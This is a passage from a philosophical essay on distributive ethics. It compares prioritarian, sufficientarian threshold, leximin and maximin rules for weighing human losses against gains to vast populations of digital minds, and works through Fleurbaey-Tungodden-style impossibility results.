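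Giving no weight to welfare above a threshold violates Strong Pareto. Raising all 8 trillion digital minds from 100 to 1,000 would not be an improvement, even if nobody lost anything. Lowering them all from 100 to 60 would destroy 320 trillion units of welfare but would not be a change for the worse, and it would count as an improvement if it raised one human from 50 to 50.001.

A defender of the cap might reply that nobody can be better off than the cap allows. Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* quotes such a view from the philosopher Lasse Nielsen, for whom the threshold is the point above which a person cannot become better off in terms of the relevant value. If that value were welfare, a function that is flat above the threshold would ignore nobody's gains, because nobody could gain welfare beyond that point. But the standard case stipulates that digital minds are better off at 101 than at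 100, so to use this defence we would have to deny that the policy benefits them at all.

Letting g keep rising very slightly past 60 restores Strong Pareto, but it also brings back a finite break-even ratio. If g is a straight line below 60 and a unit above 60 counts a trillionth as much as a unit below, 40 trillion digital minds per human are enough to balance the losses in the standard case.

### An absolute line, and the argument from compassion

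A lexical threshold avoids this choice by using gains above the line only to break ties. The idea comes from sufficientarianism, the view that what matters most is that everyone has enough. Crisp (2003) argues for a version of it in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, using a small case of swamping. Ten people have a welfare level of 1 and 15,000 have a level of 98. We can relieve severe pain for the ten, which raises each of them by 50, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which raises them by 1. Crisp gives the step from 1 to 2 a weight of 100, the next step 99, and so on down. Pain relief then scores 37,750 and the chocolates score 45,000. Even 12,584 chocolates would have outweighed the pain relief, and different weights would only change how many it takes.

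Crisp also doubts that priority makes sense at high levels. If we could give fine wine either to ten people at 80 or to ten people at 90, and each would benefit equally, he sees no reason to favour those at 80. To explain both reactions, he imagines an impartial spectator who puts himself in the position of everyone affected and feels compassion for those who are badly off. This compassion, and the priority based on it, stops once someone has enough. Benefits to people below that point have absolute priority over benefits to people above it.

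Crisp asks whether the line should be higher in a universe with trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. His intuition is that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough" for any being. If he is right, very happy digital minds would not raise the line. But if humans at a welfare level of 50 already have such lives, the line is no higher than 50, and a loss that leaves them at or above the line gets no special weight.

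The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns Crisp's view into a scoring rule with two steps, for some threshold T:

1. Count everyone above T as if they were exactly at T, apply a concave g to each level, and add up the results. The outcome with the higher sum is better.
2. If those sums are equal, count everyone below T as if they were exactly at T, and add up the welfare levels. The outcome with the higher sum is better.

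The second step adds up welfare without weighting it, so the rule is utilitarian when everyone affected is above the line. In *Priority or Sufficiency …or Both?*, Brown (2005) accepts Crisp's objections to the prioritarian views Crisp considered, but proposes another that avoids them. As the encyclopedia states this view, the second step also applies a concave function, so the worse off still have some priority above the line.

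With T = 60, both versions reject the policy in the standard case. The first step counts the humans' fall from 50 to 10 in full, and counts every digital mind as at 60 before and after. The digital minds' gains would matter only if the first step produced a tie.

Holtug replies to the argument from compassion with an example, reported in the encyclopedia. Suppose that welfare is proportional to length of life, and that a life of 100 years is exactly at the threshold. In one outcome, half the population lives for 300 years and the other half for 100. In the other, everyone lives for 200 years. Under Crisp's rule these outcomes are equally good, since nobody is below the threshold and the total is the same. Yet if we had a life-extending drug to distribute, most of us would think it better to share it equally. So either compassion does not stop at the threshold, or it is a poor guide to distribution.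 The reply counts against the utilitarian second step, but not against Brown's version, which also ranks the equal outcome higher.

The case becomes more pressing if digital minds can live for thousands of subjective years. Humans with 100 good years would be far worse off than such minds, but Crisp's rule would give them no priority unless they fell below its threshold.

### What the line costs

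Both versions of the rule violate Continuity. With T = 60, (60, 1,000) is better than (60, 100), because they tie on the first step and the second step favours the larger gain. But (60 − ε, 1,000) is worse than (60, 100) for any positive ε, because one person is below T.

Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, argue that this is a practical defect as well as a theoretical one. We have no precise scale for comparing people's welfare, so if a tiny change in someone's level can flip a rule's verdict, a small measurement error can flip it too. The worry is greater when we have to place humans and digital minds on one scale. If we cannot tell whether a human is at 59.9 or 60.1, we may not know whether that person's loss of a tenth of a unit has absolute priority over trillions of other benefits.

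Cato and Chung were responding partly to Ben Davies, who defends sufficientarianism by distinguishing continuity in welfare from continuity in everything that matters morally. Two outcomes could be very close in welfare but far apart in something else, such as people's autonomy, and the jump in the ranking might reflect that difference. This position is coherent, but if autonomy explains why the threshold matters, then concern for autonomy, rather than priority to the worse off, is protecting the humans.

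Giving up Continuity isn't enough to prevent swamping. The encyclopedia describes a rule that ranks outcomes by one concave function and breaks ties with another. It violates Continuity, but digital minds can outweigh humans under it just as they can under ordinary prioritarianism. Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, consider rules for a population of fixed size that satisfy Anonymity, Strong Pareto, Separability and convexity, which requires any average of two outcomes to be at least as good as the worse of them. They prove that such rules are essentially of two kinds. The first kind ranks outcomes by the sum of some continuous, increasing function of welfare whenever those sums differ, and the second contains an absolute threshold. If the function in the first kind stays the same as the population grows, the break-even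 ratio is finite. Protecting humans at every ratio with one unchanging rule that satisfies these four axioms therefore requires a threshold.

Knight's main objection to such a threshold is that it is excessive. With the threshold at 100, he compares an outcome in which ten people are at 200 and one is at 99 with another in which all eleven are at 100. Under the threshold rule, the second is better, and it would still be better if it left billions of people at 100 instead of 200. If the threshold were 60, it would be better to lower 8 trillion digital minds from 100 to 60 in order to raise one human from 59.9 to 60. This is swamping in reverse, because a tiny gain for one person outweighs enormous losses to everyone else.

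Crisp tries to avoid such results by exempting trivial benefits from absolute priority. Knight, drawing on Holtug, replies that the difference between a trivial and a non-trivial benefit may be tiny. If the cut-off is a gain of one unit, then a gain of 0.99 has no absolute priority, while a gain of 1 outweighs any benefit above the threshold. The exemption removes the most embarrassing examples but adds a second jump to the rule. Crisp also accepts the result for non-trivial benefits. With the threshold at 25, he would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than any number of people from 26 to 100.

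Knight also cites Holtug's observation that ordinary policy often lets small benefits to many people outweigh grave harms to a few. We build major bridges partly to shorten commutes, knowing that the work will probably kill or injure someone. Knight adds the example of an airport terminal that would only give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, although a few builders would probably be seriously injured. These examples count against a ban on aggregation across the line. They give weaker support to the policy in the standard case, because each builder runs only a small risk, whereas every human in that case is certain to lose four-fifths of their welfare.

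Knight suggests that sufficientarians instead give people below the threshold extra weight but not absolute priority. In the "weak sufficientarianism" that *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes, priority fades smoothly to zero as people approach the threshold, and above it only the size of benefits and the number of recipients count. Suppose a unit of welfare has a weight of 1 above 60, and the weight rises by 0.8 for each unit below 60. A unit at 10 then counts 41 times as much as a unit at 100, and the break-even ratio in the standard case is exactly 1,000. This approach removes the jump in the ranking, but it also removes the protection against larger populations.

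### When both groups are on the same side

Even an absolute line helps only if it separates the humans' losses from the digital minds' gains. With γ = 2 wherever the rule applies a concave function, the break-even ratios in the standard case are:

| Position of the line | Crisp's version | Brown's version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or lower | 40 | 808 |
| Above 10, up to 100 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
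| 101 or higher | 808 | 808 |

If the line is at 10 or lower, the humans never fall below it, and Crisp's version gives them no more protection than utilitarianism does. If it is at 101 or higher, everyone affected is below it and ordinary prioritarian weights apply. A line at 60 doesn't protect the humans either if the digital minds start at 40 instead of 100, because 132 digital minds per human, each gaining one unit, are then enough to justify the humans' fall from 50 to 10.

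Crisp discusses a similar case in which the threshold is 25. We can either release one person from a torture chamber, raising them from 1 to 20, or cure the migraines of several thousand people, raising each from 20 to 21. He replies that his principle could give the size of each benefit enough weight to favour the torture victim. That is true for several thousand people, but if the rule adds up fixed weights below the line, curing some larger number of migraines must outweigh releasing the victim. With γ = 2, curing 400 migraines is enough, and with γ = 3, about 4,300.

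The threshold can also work against humans. If it is at 30 and a digital mind is at 5, raising that one mind to 6 has absolute priority over keeping any number of humans at 50 rather than 31. Crisp recognizes that his view has similar implications for animals. If the threshold is 5, giving better biscuits to a contented dog at level 3 takes priority over relieving the considerable pain of a thousand humans at level 6. He is willing to take this conclusion seriously, but he also mentions an alternative from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. It would tie compassion to how well an individual fares relative to some appropriate standard, so a contented dog, or a simple digital mind whose life is going as well as it can, might not count as badly off.

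Further thresholds can separate the two groups in more cases. One at 30 would protect the humans from digital minds that start at 40, and one at 20 would favour the torture victim over any number of people with migraines. Each new threshold gives people below it absolute priority over people above it. Nakada and Sakamoto show that if there is a threshold at every rational number, so that one lies between any two different welfare levels, the rule is leximin.

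## What leximin protects, and what it does not

We can arrive at leximin by adding more and more thresholds or by continually raising the priority parameter γ. *A note on extreme inequality aversion* (Hammond 1975) first made the connection between raising γ and leximin. *Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion* (Bosmans 2005) describes leximin as the limit of the Atkinson family as the parameter goes to infinity. Bosmans assumes a fixed number of people, which matters a great deal when digital minds can multiply.

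### How steeper weights approach leximin

When γ is above 1, the better of two outcomes is the one with the smaller sum of w^(1−γ), a term that is large for people who are badly off. Suppose we list the welfare levels in each outcome from lowest to highest, and at the first position where the lists differ, outcome A has level p and outcome B has a lower level q. Leximin then prefers A. Earlier positions contribute equally to both sums, so we can ignore them.

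If m positions remain, counting this one, A's remaining sum is at most m × p^(1−γ), because nobody left in A is below p. B's remaining sum is at least q^(1−γ), from this position alone. So A is certain to win once (p/q)^(γ−1) is greater than m, which means

γ > 1 + ln m / ln(p/q)

A finite set of distributions contains finitely many pairs, each with its own bound, so any γ above the highest bound ranks the whole set as leximin does.

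In the standard case, with one human and a thousand digital minds, the lists first differ at the lowest position, where the human is at 50 without the policy and at 10 with it. The formula gives a γ of 1 + ln 1,001 / ln 5, or about 5.3. A γ of 2.13 is enough in this case, but the formula gives a higher value because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of everyone else.

*Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) proves a version of the same result for the practical problem of choosing a few people to spread information through a community. One application is training residents of Sitka, Alaska, to teach their neighbours about landslides. There are only finitely many ways to choose the trainees, so beyond some value of the parameter the best choice is always the one that leximin would make. In simulations, moderate values were enough. But the simulated town had fewer than 6,000 people,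 so ln m was below 9, whereas it is almost 30 for 8 trillion digital minds.

No fixed γ matches leximin at every population size, because the break-even ratio is always finite. With γ = 13, the policy in the standard case counts as an improvement once there are about 8.9 trillion digital minds per human, but leximin still ranks it as worse. Even with only two people, no fixed γ matches leximin in every comparison. Leximin ranks (50, 50) above (50 − ε, 100) for any positive ε, while every Atkinson function ranks the second higher once ε is small enough.

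Giving more priority to the worse off doesn't always move the verdict steadily toward leximin's either. When digital minds start at 20 instead of 100, moderate priority hurts the humans. With 36 digital minds per human, the policy then makes things worse at γ = 0, better at γ = 1.5 and worse again at γ = 3. The policy also makes things worse under leximin, so a utilitarian who adopts a moderate priority for the worse off moves away from leximin in this case.

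Bosmans proves more generally that for any two values of γ, there is a pair of distributions where the less unequal one is better under the lower γ but worse under the higher γ. Economists usually call one income distribution less unequal than another if the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and every other bottom fraction have at least as large a share of the total, and some have a larger one. So a higher γ is not more egalitarian in every comparison, even though it always gives more relative weight to the lower of two levels.

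*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) cites a proof that no formula can reproduce leximin's ranking exactly if it gives each distribution a single score. Suppose there were such a formula. For every positive number t, leximin ranks (t, t + 2) above (t, t + 1), so there must be a gap between their scores. If t increases even slightly, both new scores must be higher than both old ones, because the worst-off person has gained. The gaps for different values of t therefore never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each t would need its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

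### Full protection in the standard case

Under leximin, no number of digital minds can justify the policy in the standard case. The humans are already the worst-off group, and the policy makes them even worse off. Leximin compares the worst off first, so it rejects the policy without considering the digital minds' gains.

Under leximin, the size of the loss makes no difference. A policy that lowered humans from 50 to 49.99 and raised every digital mind from 100 to a million would also make things worse. Atkinson weights just strong enough to block the original policy would easily allow this one.

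The number of humans who lose makes no difference to leximin either. Suppose only one human falls from 50 to 10, while 8 trillion digital minds gain one unit each. With 8 trillion beneficiaries for one victim, γ must be about 13 to prevent the loss. Leximin prevents it, just as it prevents the same loss for all 8 billion humans.

This protection holds even if someone unaffected by the policy is worse off than the humans. If a digital mind is at 1 whether or not the policy goes ahead, its position cancels out, and leximin then compares how the humans fare. Maximin, a simpler rule that considers only the worst-off position, would treat the two outcomes as tied, regardless of what happened to everyone else.

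The protection fails if the policy helps that mind at all. If the mind rises from 1 to 1.1, leximin ranks the policy as better even though all 8 billion humans fall to 10. With γ = 2, the same gain outweighs only one human's loss. Absolute priority therefore protects humans completely from the claims of beings who are better off, but not at all from the claims of anyone worse off than the humans would be after their loss. In a population of trillions, almost any large policy will affect someone near the bottom, and under leximin the effect on that individual could determine whether the policy is ranked as better, regardless of its effects on everyone else.

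### The headache objection

Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, place leximin at the opposite extreme from utilitarianism. The usual objection is that leximin goes too far in favouring the worse off, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a medical example. Darsh and some other people all have a serious chronic illness, but Darsh is slightly worse off because he also gets occasional tension headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly more severe or cure all the others of their illness. Leximin favours preventing the worse headaches, whether there is one other person or thousands.

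To compare this with ordinary prioritarianism, suppose that Darsh is at 40 and would fall to 39.9 if his headaches worsened, while each of the others is at 41 and would rise to 60 if cured. Curing one person counts about 123 times as much as preventing Darsh's loss when γ = 2, and about 60 times as much when γ = 6. For preventing Darsh's loss to take priority, γ must be about 69 against a single cure and about 280 against a thousand cures.

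The example is a problem for leximin even for people who dislike swamping. The standard case seems wrong because numbers make up for the smallness of each benefit. When the group contains only one person, numbers play no part, but leximin still favors the person who would lose a tenth of a unit over the one who would gain 19, because the first starts one unit lower. A view that compared people one at a time and gave priority to whoever had the most at stake could protect the humans in the standard case and still cure the illness. Leximin can't do both, because it ranks outcomes by the worst-off position that changes, regardless of how much each person stands to gain or lose.

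A defender of leximin could reply that real comparisons are rarely so precise, and that we should treat people at 40 and 41 as equally badly off. That would avoid the result in this example, but it replaces leximin with a rule that sorts people into broad bands, and the same problem would return at the edge of each band. Leximin may also be harder to avoid than the example suggests, since Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that some plausible conditions, including one that forbids a form of swamping, together lead towards it.

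### The milder price of γ = 6

Someone who wants strong protection without accepting the headache result could choose a high but finite γ. With γ = 6, humans in the standard case are protected until there are about 2 million digital minds per human. The drawback is that a very small gain at welfare 10 counts a million times as much as an equal gain at 100. Raising one person from 10 to 11 outweighs a one-unit loss for each of about 736,000 digital minds at 100.

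Many people who accept some priority for the worse off would refuse to make such a large sacrifice. But it has a limit. Under leximin, raising one person from 10 to 10.001 would justify lowering all 8 trillion digital minds from 100 to 11. With γ = 6, it would not justify lowering even one of them that far, because the weighted loss would be more than a thousand times the weighted gain.

With γ = 6, the priority given to the worse off also shrinks as people's levels get closer. A unit at 40 counts only about 1.16 times as much as one at 41, which is why Darsh's headaches do not prevent the cure. Leximin gives the person at 40 the same absolute priority over someone at 41 as over someone at a million. It gives humans extra protection when they are outnumbered by more than 2 million to one, but it also ignores the size of the gap.

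### Dividing a fixed stock of resources

In the standard case, the policy fixes what each group gains or loses, and the moral rule determines only whether to accept the policy. The results are quite different when the rule determines how to divide a fixed stock of resources.

Suppose that one unit of resources gives a human k_h units of welfare and a digital mind k_d units, however much each already has. If each human receives r_h units of resources and each digital mind receives r_d, their welfare levels are k_h × r_h and k_d × r_d. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to expect k_d to be much larger than k_h, including digital minds' lower living costs and faster subjective time.

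Now move a very small amount of resources from a human to a digital mind. Each unit moved costs the human k_h units of welfare, with weight (k_h × r_h)^(−γ), and gives the digital mind k_d units, with weight (k_d × r_d)^(−γ). At the best division, such a move changes nothing, so the weighted loss equals the weighted gain:

k_h × (k_h × r_h)^(−γ) = k_d × (k_d × r_d)^(−γ)

Rearranging gives the ratio of resources per head:

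r_h / r_d = (k_h / k_d)^((1−γ)/γ)

The size of each group does not appear in this formula. It determines only how far the stock has to stretch.

Suppose that a digital mind is 1,000 times as efficient as a human at turning resources into welfare, and that there are 1,000 digital minds per human. Suppose also that there are 100 units of resources per human, and that each unit gives a human one unit of welfare. If humans had all the resources, each would have a welfare level of 100.

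| Rule | Resources per human, relative to a digital mind | Human share of the stock | Human welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| γ = 2 | 32 | 3% | 3 | 97 |
| γ = 6 | 316 | 24% | 24 | 76 |
| Leximin | 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

A utilitarian would give everything to the digital minds. Leximin equalises welfare, since any other division would leave someone below the common level. A human needs 1,000 times as many resources as a digital mind to be equally well off, and there are 1,000 digital minds per human, so each group gets half.

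The table also shows how far a given γ can fall short of protecting humans. In the standard case, γ = 2 protected humans from falling to 10 with up to 808 digital minds per human. Here, with 1,000 per human, it leaves them at 3. Digital minds in this problem would have nothing if humans kept the whole stock, so their first units of welfare have great weight. After that, because digital minds use resources so efficiently, holding resources back for humans means giving up a lot of digital minds' welfare.

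As digital minds become more efficient, they get more welfare from each unit of resources, which strengthens their claim, but they are also better off with what they already have, which lowers their priority. When γ is below 1, the first effect is stronger and humans lose. At γ = 1, the effects cancel, and everyone gets the same amount of resources whatever their efficiency. When γ is above 1, the second effect is stronger and humans gain. Raising digital minds' efficiency from a thousand to a million times that of humans would increase the human share of resources from 3 to 50 per cent at γ = 2, and from 50 to 99.9 per cent under leximin.

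A high γ can therefore protect humans from digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into welfare, but not from a growing number of such minds.

### How everyone's welfare can fall together

If the digital population grows from a thousand to a million per human, while the stock and the thousandfold difference in efficiency stay the same, the human share of resources under leximin falls from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Human welfare falls from 50 to about 0.1, and so does the welfare of every digital mind.

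With n digital minds per human, everyone's welfare under leximin is 100 / (1 + n/1,000):

| Digital minds per human | Human share under leximin | Everyone's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 100 | 91% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 9 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.1 |

Leximin stops humans from being pushed below others, but it allows them to be brought down to a low level that everyone shares. No one is better off than the humans at any point in this table, so the division is acceptable under leximin, and keeping more for the humans would make the worst-off digital minds even worse off.

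A lower γ would not help humans here. When there are a million digital minds per human, humans' share is about 0.03 per cent at γ = 6 and 0.003 per cent at γ = 2. Leximin gives humans more than any Atkinson function does, but they still end up with almost nothing. The digital minds do hardly better, since each would reach a level of only 0.1 even if they took the entire stock. This differs from swamping in the standard case, where the digital minds were already well off and gained a little more.

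Humans can also receive a large share of resources and still be poorly protected. Suppose that a human needs 20 units of resources to reach zero welfare, and gains one unit of welfare for each further unit of resources. Leximin then gives humans about 20 per cent of all resources, even when there are a million digital minds per human. Unlike an equal payment to everyone, leximin takes account of humans' greater needs, so it does not let them starve while digital minds live comfortably. But their welfare is still only about 0.08, which makes their lives barely worth living.

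A single being can have the same effect as a large population if it is inefficient enough at turning resources into welfare. Suppose the 8 billion humans, with 100 units of resources each, share the world with one mind that needs a trillion units for each unit of welfare. Leximin gives that mind more than 99 per cent of all resources and leaves everyone with about 0.8 units of welfare. With γ = 2, the mind gets about 0.01 per cent of resources and humans stay very close to 100. In this case, absolute priority makes humans more vulnerable than moderate priority does.

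So far the stock has been fixed, but digital minds would probably also produce resources. Suppose that each one adds q units to the stock. With the original thousandfold difference in efficiency, and no minimum needs for humans, everyone's welfare under leximin becomes (100 + n × q) / (1 + n/1,000). If q is 0.1, the amount needed to bring a digital mind to 100, everyone stays at 100 however many digital minds there are. If q is larger, humans gain from each new digital mind. If q is only 0.01, everyone's welfare falls towards 10 as the digital population grows. Leximin protected humans from falling to that level in the standard case, but here it would bring them down to it, because the digital minds would be at 10 as well.

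Shulman and Bostrom expect that natural resources could eventually limit growth, so q might not stay high. They also suggest that limits on creating digital minds might be acceptable, since societies would probably restrict human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies could, for instance, set quotas or require parents to post a bond that covers their children's needs. In the model with a fixed stock, a quota of 100 digital minds per human would keep everyone at about 91, whereas no choice of γ could keep humans above 0.1 once there were a million per human.

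## Why blocking swamping at every population size leads towards absolute priority

Many people would like a rule between ordinary prioritarianism, which always lets large enough numbers outweigh the worst off, and leximin, which never does. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden show that there is little room for one. They prove that anyone who accepts replication invariance, and who denies that tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, must accept maximin. Maximin favours the worst off even when a tiny gain to them means large losses for any number of well-off people.

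### The two demands

The theorem sets two demands against each other. Minimal non-aggregation requires that a large gain to a very badly off person beats tiny losses to any number of the best off. More exactly, there are a low welfare level p and a higher level q, and a large gain G₁ and a smaller loss s₁, such that outcome v is at least as good as outcome u whenever:

- one of the worst-off people, i, gains at least G₁ and stays at or below the low level: uᵢ + G₁ ≤ vᵢ ≤ p
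- each of the best-off people who lose, j, loses at most s₁ and stays at or above the high level: vⱼ ≥ uⱼ − s₁ and vⱼ ≥ q
- nobody else's welfare changes.

Suppose that G₁ is 40, s₁ is 1, p is 60 and q is 90. Raising one human from 10 to 50 is then worth lowering every digital mind from 101 to 100, however many there are. It follows that lowering one human from 50 to 10 so that digital minds can rise from 100 to 101 is never an improvement. Minimal non-aggregation therefore blocks swamping at every population size, at least in trade-offs between those at the very bottom and those at the very top.

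Minimal non-aggregation requires less than most opponents of swamping want. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that Scanlon would rescue Jones from the transmitter room whether or not Jones is the worst-off person, whereas minimal non-aggregation protects only the worst off, and only against the best off. The priority is also not absolute, since a larger loss to the best off might still outweigh the gain to the worst off.

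Minimal aggregation requires that, for some population size n, a small enough loss to one person can be outweighed by large enough gains to everyone else. For any distribution u of that size, there are a small loss s₂ and a larger gain G₂ such that a distribution v is at least as good as u whenever vᵢ ≥ uᵢ − s₂ for one person i and vⱼ ≥ uⱼ + G₂ for every other person j.

The amounts can differ from one distribution to the next. If the one person is desperately poor, s₂ could be a billionth of a unit and G₂ a million units. Sakamoto thinks this makes the demand too weak, because a rule can satisfy it and still let a very small sacrifice by one person override very large benefits to a huge population. But weak demands are harder to reject, which makes the theorem's conclusion harder to avoid.

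Ordinary prioritarianism satisfies minimal aggregation and violates minimal non-aggregation, because its break-even ratio is always finite. Leximin does the opposite, because it ranks a change as worse if the only person who loses is the worst off, however small the loss and however large everyone else's gains.

### A hundred small steps

Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the conflict with 500 people, 100 of them very badly off and 400 very well off. They suppose that minimal non-aggregation applies to people below 10 and people above 80, and that a gain of 2 or more to one of the worst off is enough to justify a loss of up to 1 for each of the best off. They then construct a chain of outcomes:

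| Outcome | The 100 badly off people | The 400 well-off people |
|---|---|---|
| Z0 | All at 0 | All at 200 |
| Z1 | One at 3, 99 at 0 | All at 199 |
| Z2 | Two at 3, 98 at 0 | All at 198 |
| … | … | … |
| Z99 | 99 at 3, one at 0 | All at 101 |
| Z100 | All at 3 | All at 100 |

Each step raises one badly off person's welfare by 3 and lowers every well-off person's welfare by 1. Each outcome is therefore better than the one before it, so Z0 cannot be better than Z100 unless the ranking is cyclic.

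Now take only five people, and compare

X = <3, 100, 100, 100, 100>
Y = <0, 200, 200, 200, 200>

Suppose that, under minimal aggregation, a change is an improvement if there are at least five people, one of them loses less than 5, and everyone else gains at least 50. If we move from X to Y, the first person loses 3 and each of the others gains 100, so Y is better than X.

Replication invariance implies that 100 copies of Y are also better than 100 copies of X. 100 copies of Y make up Z0 (100 people at 0 and 400 at 200), and 100 copies of X make up Z100 (100 people at 3 and 400 at 100). So Z0 is better than Z100, which contradicts the result of the chain.

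The chain works because each gain goes to a different person, while the losses fall on the same 400 people every time. No one loses more than one unit in any single step, but by the end each of the 400 has lost 100 units and none of the badly off has gained more than 3.

A prioritarian who uses the square root as the priority function (γ = 0.5) rejects the first step. Raising one person from 0 to 3 adds about 1.73 to the moral total, and lowering one person from 200 to 199 subtracts about 0.035. The step is therefore an improvement only if there are at most 48 well-off people, and here there are 400. Leximin counts every step as an improvement, but it has a problem in the five-person case, where it ranks X above Y. It would do so even if moving from X to Y took only a millionth of a unit from the first person and gave each of the others a million units.

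### From a ban on swamping to maximin

The same mechanism explains why minimal non-aggregation leads to absolute priority. Suppose the 8 billion humans are at 10 and the 8 trillion digital minds are at 200. As before, one human gains 40 units, rising from 10 to 50, and every digital mind loses one. Minimal non-aggregation implies that this change does not make things worse. Pigou-Dalton transfers can then spread that human's 40-unit gain evenly over all 8 billion humans, which is an improvement.

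After 100 rounds, every digital mind has fallen from 200 to 100 and every human has gained half a millionth of a unit. No round made things worse, so neither did the whole series. We began by refusing to take 40 units from one human to give digital minds one unit each, and this has led us to accept halving the welfare of 8 trillion digital minds for a benefit that no human could notice.

This argument assumes only Pigou-Dalton and transitivity, the principle that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Replication invariance then extends the conclusion to small populations. If the change is acceptable for 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, it must also be acceptable for one human and a thousand digital minds. Since we can make the number of copies as large as we like, the change is acceptable however small the human's gain.

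For a single pair of levels p and q, the argument covers only cases where the worst off stay below p and the best off stay above q. If the ban on swamping holds for every pair, the rule must be what Sakamoto describes as a refinement of maximin. Such rules favour whichever outcome has the higher worst-off position and can differ only in how they break ties.

Sakamoto also derives leximin using a stronger condition, strong non-aggregation, which has no low or high level. It requires that for every gain, however small, there is some smaller loss such that one person's gain justifies that loss for any number of people who remain better off than the gainer. The loss can depend on the size of the gain, but not on how well off anyone is. Sakamoto shows that a transitive ranking satisfies Anonymity, Strong Pareto, replication invariance and strong non-aggregation if and only if it ranks populations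 of equal size by leximin.

Suppose a gain of 0.1 for one worse-off person justifies a loss of 0.001 for each better-off person. There are 989,000 humans at 10 and any number of digital minds per human, all at 1,000. The humans are raised to 10.1 one at a time, and each step takes 0.001 from every digital mind. When the last human has gained, the digital minds have fallen from 1,000 to 11. By replication invariance, it is just as acceptable to lower a thousand digital minds from 1,000 to 11 to raise one human from 10 to 10.1. This derivation does not use Pigou-Dalton, so the priority for the worse off comes entirely from the ban on swamping.

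Sakamoto explains intuitively why replication invariance has such drastic effects. Under a rule that satisfies it, one person in a population of n contributes only in proportion to 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the rest of the population contributes in proportion to (n − 1)/n. For one person's large gain to outweigh everyone else's small losses at every n, that person's welfare has to count infinitely more than theirs.

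### Weaker demands and the same conflict

Even these demands may be too strong. Fleurbaey and colleagues start from a version of minimal non-aggregation without fixed levels, which they think has two problems. It could give priority to a person whose gain lifts them well above the average, and it could require an enormous total loss to give a trivial benefit to someone who is already extremely well off, just because others are slightly better off still. Minimal aggregation also looks doubtful when there are only two people, since it would let a large gain to one justify a small loss to the other, even if the loser is the worse off of the two.

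They therefore weaken both demands. Priority applies only to people who are below a fixed low level and stay below average after they gain, and only against people above a fixed high level. Aggregation applies only in sufficiently large populations. They also drop Pareto and replace transitivity with acyclicity, which only forbids a ranking from running in a circle. The conflict remains, and the chain of 500 people already fits these weaker conditions. If priority applies only when the worst-off person's gain is big enough to matter, the conflict remains once we add Pigou-Dalton.

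The conflict remains even if we stop ranking outcomes and ask only which options are permissible. Suppose we have to choose one of the outcomes from Z0 to Z100. Each outcome before Z100 is impermissible because in the next one, another badly off person has 3 more units and each of the best off has only one unit less. Z100 is impermissible because in Z0, most people have 100 more units and each of the others has only 3 fewer. So none of the options is permissible.

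### How large the population has to be

Although replication invariance covers populations of every size, the contradiction already appears at a finite size that we can calculate. Considering only realistic populations therefore may not avoid the theorem.

Suppose that minimal aggregation holds in a group of one human and a thousand digital minds, so that lowering the human from 10 to 9 is acceptable if each digital mind rises from 100 to 200. After this change, 4,041 copies of the group contain 4,041 humans at 9 and about 4 million digital minds at 200. Each application of minimal non-aggregation gives one human 40 units and takes one unit from every digital mind, and the human's gain is then spread evenly over all the humans. After 101 rounds, the digital minds are at 99 and the humans are just below 10, so everyone is worse off than at the start.

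Everyone is now slightly worse off than in 4,041 copies of the original group, where humans were at 10 and digital minds at 100. By Pareto, the copies of the original are therefore better than this final outcome. Since the final outcome is no worse than the copies in which humans were at 9 and digital minds at 200, the copies of the original must be better than those copies too. But minimal aggregation and replication invariance together imply that the copies of the original are not better. The contradiction requires a total population of about 4 million.

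In general, the required size is roughly

N ≈ n × (G₁ / s₂) × (G₂ / s₁)

where n is the size of the group in which minimal aggregation holds. The ratio G₂/s₁ is the number of rounds needed to cancel the digital minds' gains, and multiplying it by G₁/s₂ gives the number of humans among whom the benefits of those rounds must be spread to keep each human's gain below the original loss.

The required population grows as the small losses shrink, so we could try to avoid the contradiction by making the demands extremely modest. If both small losses in the example are a thousandth of a unit instead of one unit, the contradiction arises only with about 4 trillion individuals or more. That would avoid it for a country or for the present human population, but not for the standard case, which has 8 trillion digital minds, about twice as many as required.

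In *Whither Social Choice?*, Fleurbaey lists a related option, which combines a bounded population with a strong aversion to inequality. We could fix the largest population we expect and choose an Atkinson function steep enough to satisfy minimal non-aggregation up to that size. For one human against 8 trillion digital minds, this again requires a γ of about 13, which comes close to leximin when the gap is large. Raising one person from 10 to 11 then outweighs a one-unit loss for each of about 5 trillion digital minds at 100. If the population later exceeds the bound, we have to adopt a steeper priority function or allow swamping again.

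### A fixed number of gainers or a fixed proportion

The contradictions so far have used replication invariance, but Sakamoto shows that giving it up is not enough to avoid contradiction if we want a somewhat stronger form of aggregation. Minimal aggregation concerns only cases where everybody except one person gains. Quantitative aggregation requires some fixed number m such that, in any population larger than m, large gains to m or more people outweigh a small loss to one person. Sakamoto proves that no transitive ranking satisfies quantitative aggregation, minimal non-aggregation and the principle that making everyone better off is an improvement. The proof uses neither replication invariance nor Pigou-Dalton.

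Suppose that gains of 50 units to a thousand digital minds always outweigh a loss of one unit to one human. The population starts with 51 humans at 10 and 2,091,000 digital minds at 200.

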